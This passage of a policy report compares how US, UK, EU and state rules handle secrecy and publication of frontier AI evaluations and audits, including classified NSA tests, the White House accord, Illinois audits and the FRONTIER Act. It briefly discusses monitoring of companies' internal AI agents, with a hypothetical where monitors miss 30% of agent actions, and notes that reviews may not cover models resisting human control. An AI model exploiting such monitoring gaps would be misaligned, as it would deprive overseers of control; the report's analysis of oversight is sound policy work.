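- Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure while the government has access.
- The choice of "trusted partners" who can also use a model before release. Nobody outside the process knows whether these include foreign governments.

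The tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified, but the framework is not. An official told Axios that the White House was not obliged to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). According to Semafor, officials told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework later in August. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

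### Whether the secrecy is justified

Security is a strong reason to keep the tests secret. A cyberattack test written by the NSA may reveal techniques that the agency uses or weaknesses it knows about. Developers could train models to pass a published test, and a published ranking could show attackers which model to use. Publishing even the threshold might help a hostile government work out which abilities most worry American officials.

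These reasons apply much less to the framework. Knowing the rules on who signs a nondisclosure agreement, or how long a developer must wait for an answer, would hardly help an attacker. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details should remain classified but sees no justification for hiding how the government defines a covered model or what criteria it uses. It is right about the general criteria, although a precise numerical threshold might be sensitive.

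The secrecy also causes problems for companies. A small developer that received no briefing cannot easily decide whether to volunteer, and critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, worry that better-informed rivals will get a head start. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in WSGR Data Advisor (2026) that the order promises participating developers results only "as appropriate" and sets no deadlines for a response. They would also struggle to challenge the government's decision that a model is covered, because the record is classified.

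If a company announces that its new model has "completed government review", the public cannot tell whether the NSA found little danger, or found serious danger that the company then reduced or decided to accept. The review also does not necessarily cover lying, dangerous biology or resistance to human control, because the order's tests concern cyberattacks. A customer could easily mistake a narrow, secret test for general approval.

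### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord that deals with private evaluators. The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

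None of these commitments requires a company to publish anything the evaluator finds. A company could send every report to its directors, keep them all confidential and still honour the accord. The accord also leaves these matters open:

- Who may evaluate. Each company picks its own evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators the day before the signing.
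- How to evaluate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies no single testing method, although the companies will meet to agree on standards.
- What happens if a company breaks its promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that publicly promised an outside evaluation and did not commission one. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents this as an advantage of making the commitments public. But the companies made no promises about publishing the evaluations, so the FTC would have much less to enforce there. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies and may demand documents from them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments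 In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Those documents could include private evaluations, but the FTC generally keeps what it collects in an investigation confidential.

OpenAI's November agreements gave Apollo and Transluce different rights to publish, which suggests that publication will keep depending on each contract, though the government could still ask for more disclosure. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

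### Classification and commercial confidentiality

A company decides which of its own information to keep confidential and can later choose to disclose it, whereas the government decides what is classified. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, lets officials classify information whose release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, but not merely to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

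Developers cannot waive classification. If the NSA classified a model's results, the company could not publish them, however good or bad the score. Readers could not then treat silence as a bad sign, because good performers would not face the usual pressure to disclose.

Freedom of information law also treats classified records and developers' confidential data differently. Exemption 1 of the US Act covers properly classified records, and judges rarely overrule officials' assessments of national security. A developer's own data would more likely fall under Exemption 4, especially if the government had promised to keep them private. It is less clear whether CAISI could withhold its own test results, a problem that also arose in the dispute over the government's hearing aid tests.

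The framework may be the easiest document to obtain. Exemption 1 does not protect unclassified records, and agencies normally cannot withhold an adopted policy as internal deliberation. Another exemption might still cover some passages. Requesters would need to ask an agency that holds a copy, because the Act does not cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president.

In Britain, people can send freedom of information requests about AISI to its parent department. The department would have to weigh the public interest before withholding commercial information or relying on the general exemption for national security. But information that was supplied by intelligence agencies such as GCHQ, or that relates to them, is exempt regardless of the public interest.

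There is no well-documented request, refusal or appeal concerning either institute's model evaluations, so it is uncertain how courts and tribunals would apply these rules to them.

### How the institutes differ from certifiers

| | AISI | CAISI | Review under the June order | Voting machine certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it issue a decision? | No | No | Yes, on whether a model is covered | Yes |
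| Is there a public standard? | No | No | No, the threshold is classified | Yes |
| Can it demand evidence? | No | No | No, taking part is voluntary | Yes, as a condition of certification |
| What does the public see? | Selected findings | Methods, but no new model reports since June 2026 | Almost nothing | Test plans and reports |

The institutes do not certify models, so the public has no official verdict to rely on when it cannot see the evidence. AISI thought the science was too immature to justify confident assurances that a model was safe. This is a good reason not to issue certificates. It also strengthens the case for publishing findings and their limits, since customers may otherwise assume that any model a government has tested passed.

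A score means little on its own without a public standard. The UK and US belong to an international network of government institutes whose *Best Practice* guide covers how to run automated tests, but not how to interpret the results or test safeguards. An institute that publishes a score should therefore include the kind of context specified in the STREAM reporting standard.

The best argument for confidentiality is that a developer embarrassed by one report could refuse to provide its next model to an evaluator that has no power to demand evidence. The EU's AI Office is less exposed to that threat because it has the legal power to require access.

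Once a model is on sale, though, its developer has less control over who tests it. US car safety regulators can buy cars, crash them and publish the results without asking the manufacturer's permission. AISI and CAISI could test the public version of a model and publish how it performed. They would learn less than they do from a version without safeguards, but the public version is the one people use. To preserve their access to unreleased models, they could keep the pre-release results private and publish a separate report on the released model a few weeks later.

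## Laws requiring AI audits and risk reports

The British and American institutes need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to document their models' risks. Most of these laws rely on the developer's own account (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

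### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping with large cyberattacks. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

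Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a model report that describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards. The Commission's AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) states that the report must also cover how the developer uses the model to build and evaluate other models, but that the Code does not specify what the developer should disclose about this use or make public.

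Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. Signatories attach any reports by these evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

The public gets much less information. A signatory publishes a summary of the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether it is. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards.

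Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect the trade secrets, source code and confidential business information they obtain. The article keeps the exceptions in the 2016 trade secrets directive, including those for free expression and for revealing wrongdoing. The AI Office could therefore read an adverse finding and order changes without the public learning what the finding was.

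Someone could still request a model report under the EU's 2001 access rules. In the drug cases, the Court of Justice let an agency examine each document instead of presuming the whole document was confidential. AI developers would probably reply that Article 78 sets a stricter rule for their reports.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators'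 involvement.

The developer writes all of these documents. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official routinely receives that text, but every three months the state's emergency services office receives a private summary of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

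SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them narrowly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach under this rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to closely follow California's SB 53. Neither law requires an annual third-party audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but California's legislators removed the requirement.

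Two other California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 originally proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers could then cite their certification as a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill became law that year. A register would help readers judge an unfamiliar auditor, but neither bill was mainly about publishing audit findings.

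### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's law and adds an audit requirement. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but that requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins (2026)). Each large developer must then hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions.

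The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may make the auditor work on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and require confidentiality. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result.

Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest," so it is unclear whether a partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would disqualify an auditor.

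The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and the auditor's recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the audit's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings.

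This is much more than California requires, but the Act has four weaknesses:

- It tests compliance more than safety. A company with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and pass.
- It sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The 30 days begin only when the developer receives the report.
- The developer makes the redactions. The auditor has no right under the Act to publish its own version or to tell readers that a redaction has changed the report's meaning.
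- The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They have a right to request the report, but only with the redactions.

The next year's auditor could provide some check on redactions, since the audit covers the rule that redactions must be necessary and the auditor can read the previous report in full. But any criticism would come a year late, in a report that the developer also redacts.

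The grounds for redaction are the same as California's and fairly narrow. They do not include embarrassment, legal privilege or confidential business information that falls short of a trade secret. The Act also prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance, so a developer would take a legal risk by publishing a positive summary of a bad audit. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and $3 million for each later violation.

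| | EU AI Act and Code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the main document? | The developer, with tests by outside evaluators | An outside auditor | The developer | The developer |
| What do officials receive? | The full model report | The redacted audit report and private summaries of internal risks | Private summaries of internal risks | Private summaries of internal risks |
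| What must the developer publish? | A summary, where necessary for dealing with systemic risk | The redacted audit report, a summary, its framework and transparency reports | Its framework and transparency reports | Its framework and transparency reports |
| What may it withhold? | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law | As in Illinois | Much the same as in Illinois |
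| Who checks what it withholds? | The AI Office can, because it has the full report | The next auditor, a year later | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely |
| Status in late 2026 | Duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later | Signed; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | In force since January 2026 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |

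### One adverse finding under three laws

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework that monitors check every action its AI agents take inside the company. An outside evaluator finds that the monitors skipped 30% of those actions for ten weeks, and the developer has not yet fixed the fault.

In the EU, the public would probably learn very little. The Code requires outside evaluators to test models but does not require a yearly audit of a company's monitoring. If the finding undermined the developer's earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable, the developer would have to update its model report, and the AI Office would learn about the fault. But the published summary could describe the safeguards in general terms without giving the 30% figure.

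From 2028, Illinois would require the auditor to report the broken promise as a material deviation. Readers would normally learn that the monitoring had failed, why it failed and what the auditor recommended. The developer could redact which actions the monitors skipped, and perhaps the figure too while an attacker could still exploit the fault, but it would have to describe the kind of information it had removed. The Act does not require the developer to restore the passage after fixing the fault. Adding that requirement would be a simple improvement.

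California law would not have required anyone to look for the fault. If the developer had hired the evaluator voluntarily, a confidentiality agreement could have kept the report private. The developer would break the law if it failed to follow its framework or misled the public about its compliance, but the attorney general would need to find out before enforcing the law. The developer might also weaken its promise by changing the framework to cover only "most" actions. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so a careful reader might notice the new wording without learning about the ten weeks.

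### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

No developer has yet had to publish an audit under the Illinois law. New York City has had a similar requirement for hiring software since July 2023, and it has worked poorly.

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The summary gives an impact ratio for each race and sex, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Employers must also tell candidates that they use such a tool.

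For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

Wright and colleagues could not establish how many of the other employers had broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, for instance if its score counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test and do not have to tell anyone the result. An employer with no published audit may have used no tool, concluded that its tool was exempt, or ignored the law. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

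Employers' discretion also made the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for detecting discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, and readers could not tell how many had done so. Dye described the same problem in financial markets.

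The city did little to find out which explanation was right. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

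Enforcing these laws through complaints is unlikely to work, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. The public is even less likely to notice that an AI company has left its internal agents unmonitored.

The frontier laws leave less room for null compliance because they use thresholds of computing power and money to determine which developers are covered. Illinois will also require large developers to register from 2027 and will publish a list of those that do, so readers will be able to check which of them have no published audit. A developer could still claim to fall below the thresholds, but there are so few frontier developers that this would attract attention. The EU's Code is more like the New York City law, because readers who find no summary cannot tell whether the developer judged one unnecessary.

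### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The federal *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), could replace much of this state legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It divides developers into two main groups by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

Large developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. They would publish a redacted report within 30 days. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive an unredacted copy, which Illinois officials do not get.

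Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would face a tougher review. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Under Secretary. This evaluator would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, and not only whether the developer had followed its own rules. The process would work as follows:

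1. At least every six months, the evaluator sends its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The report must describe any limits on the evaluator's access.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommendations. The evaluator then has seven days to give its opinion of that response.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
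4. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary reviews it within 30 days and may read the original text in private.

The bill would also let the Under Secretary order another assessment to reproduce an evaluator's findings. This resembles the back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat. An evaluator could lose its licence if it approved a company whose safeguards proved inadequate, but it would have a defence if it had reported the problem and recommended a suitable fix, which would give evaluators a reason to record the problems they find.

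The redaction review is the bill's best disclosure provision, since none of the four existing laws has a comparable procedure. But it has serious gaps. A developer could redact information to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", and most of a safety report is about those. If an evaluator found that a developer's monitors missed 30% of agents' actions, the developer could argue that the figure would help someone evade the monitors. The Under Secretary might reject this argument, but neither the evaluator nor the public could request a review.

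Corrections would also stay private. If an evaluator decided an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. The duty to publish applies only to the regular reports, so until the next report appeared, the public could rely on a finding the evaluator had withdrawn. Freedom of information requests would not help, because the bill exempts the assessment reports and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives. Congress could fix this by requiring a one-sentence public notice of each withdrawal.

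The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House could vote in December on a package including the bill. Trahan's office told the same publication that the bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control. If Congress replaced the Illinois audit and later weakened the federal one, the public could receive less information than it was due to get in 2028.

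### Cost, security and free speech

Audits take money and staff time, and companies may have to satisfy several governments at once. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an auditor. Overlapping requirements are a more reasonable complaint, and Illinois partly addresses it by letting developers follow an equivalent federal rule in place of its own if the state's emergency management agency has approved that rule.

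A shortage of good auditors may be harder to solve than the expense. The FRONTIER Act would delay its tougher reviews until a year after the government had licensed an evaluator able to take on a client. Illinois's law has no such delay, so developers may hire firms that know a lot about auditing and little about AI. The Illinois law does require auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but a firm could meet this requirement by hiring a few contractors.

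Developers also worry that auditors will leak secrets or expose their systems to attack. Goyal and colleagues tested how much auditors gain from deeper access by training small neural networks to carry out three simulated audits. For measuring bias, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to a model's internals. But that access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had secretly swapped a model's answers. The experiments were small, and two of the three used simple models made for the purpose. They still suggest that legislators could reduce the security risk by giving auditors only the access each audit needs, as long as that includes deep access when a developer might be deceiving them.

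Giving governments the full report creates another target for hackers. Illinois limits this risk by giving officials only the redacted version, but they then cannot judge the redactions. Letting officials read the original on the developer's premises would be safer than having no check on the redactions.

The free-speech objection applies mainly in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually allow rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are more skeptical of rules that require companies to give opinions on disputed subjects. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments went to the state in confidence. It also ruled against a requirement that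 social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. xAI has challenged California's training-data law as compelled speech.

A developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are opinions too. That objection is plausible against a law that makes companies forecast disasters. It is much weaker against an audit finding that monitors skipped 30% of agents' actions when the company had promised to check them all, because whether the company kept that promise is a matter of fact.

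States could reduce the legal risk by publishing the auditor's report themselves. Illinois already receives a redacted copy, and the Act exempts only unredacted versions from the state's freedom of information law. If Illinois published the redacted copy, it could stop requiring developers to summarise the findings in their own words. Readers would lose little, because developers have a strong incentive to write flattering summaries.
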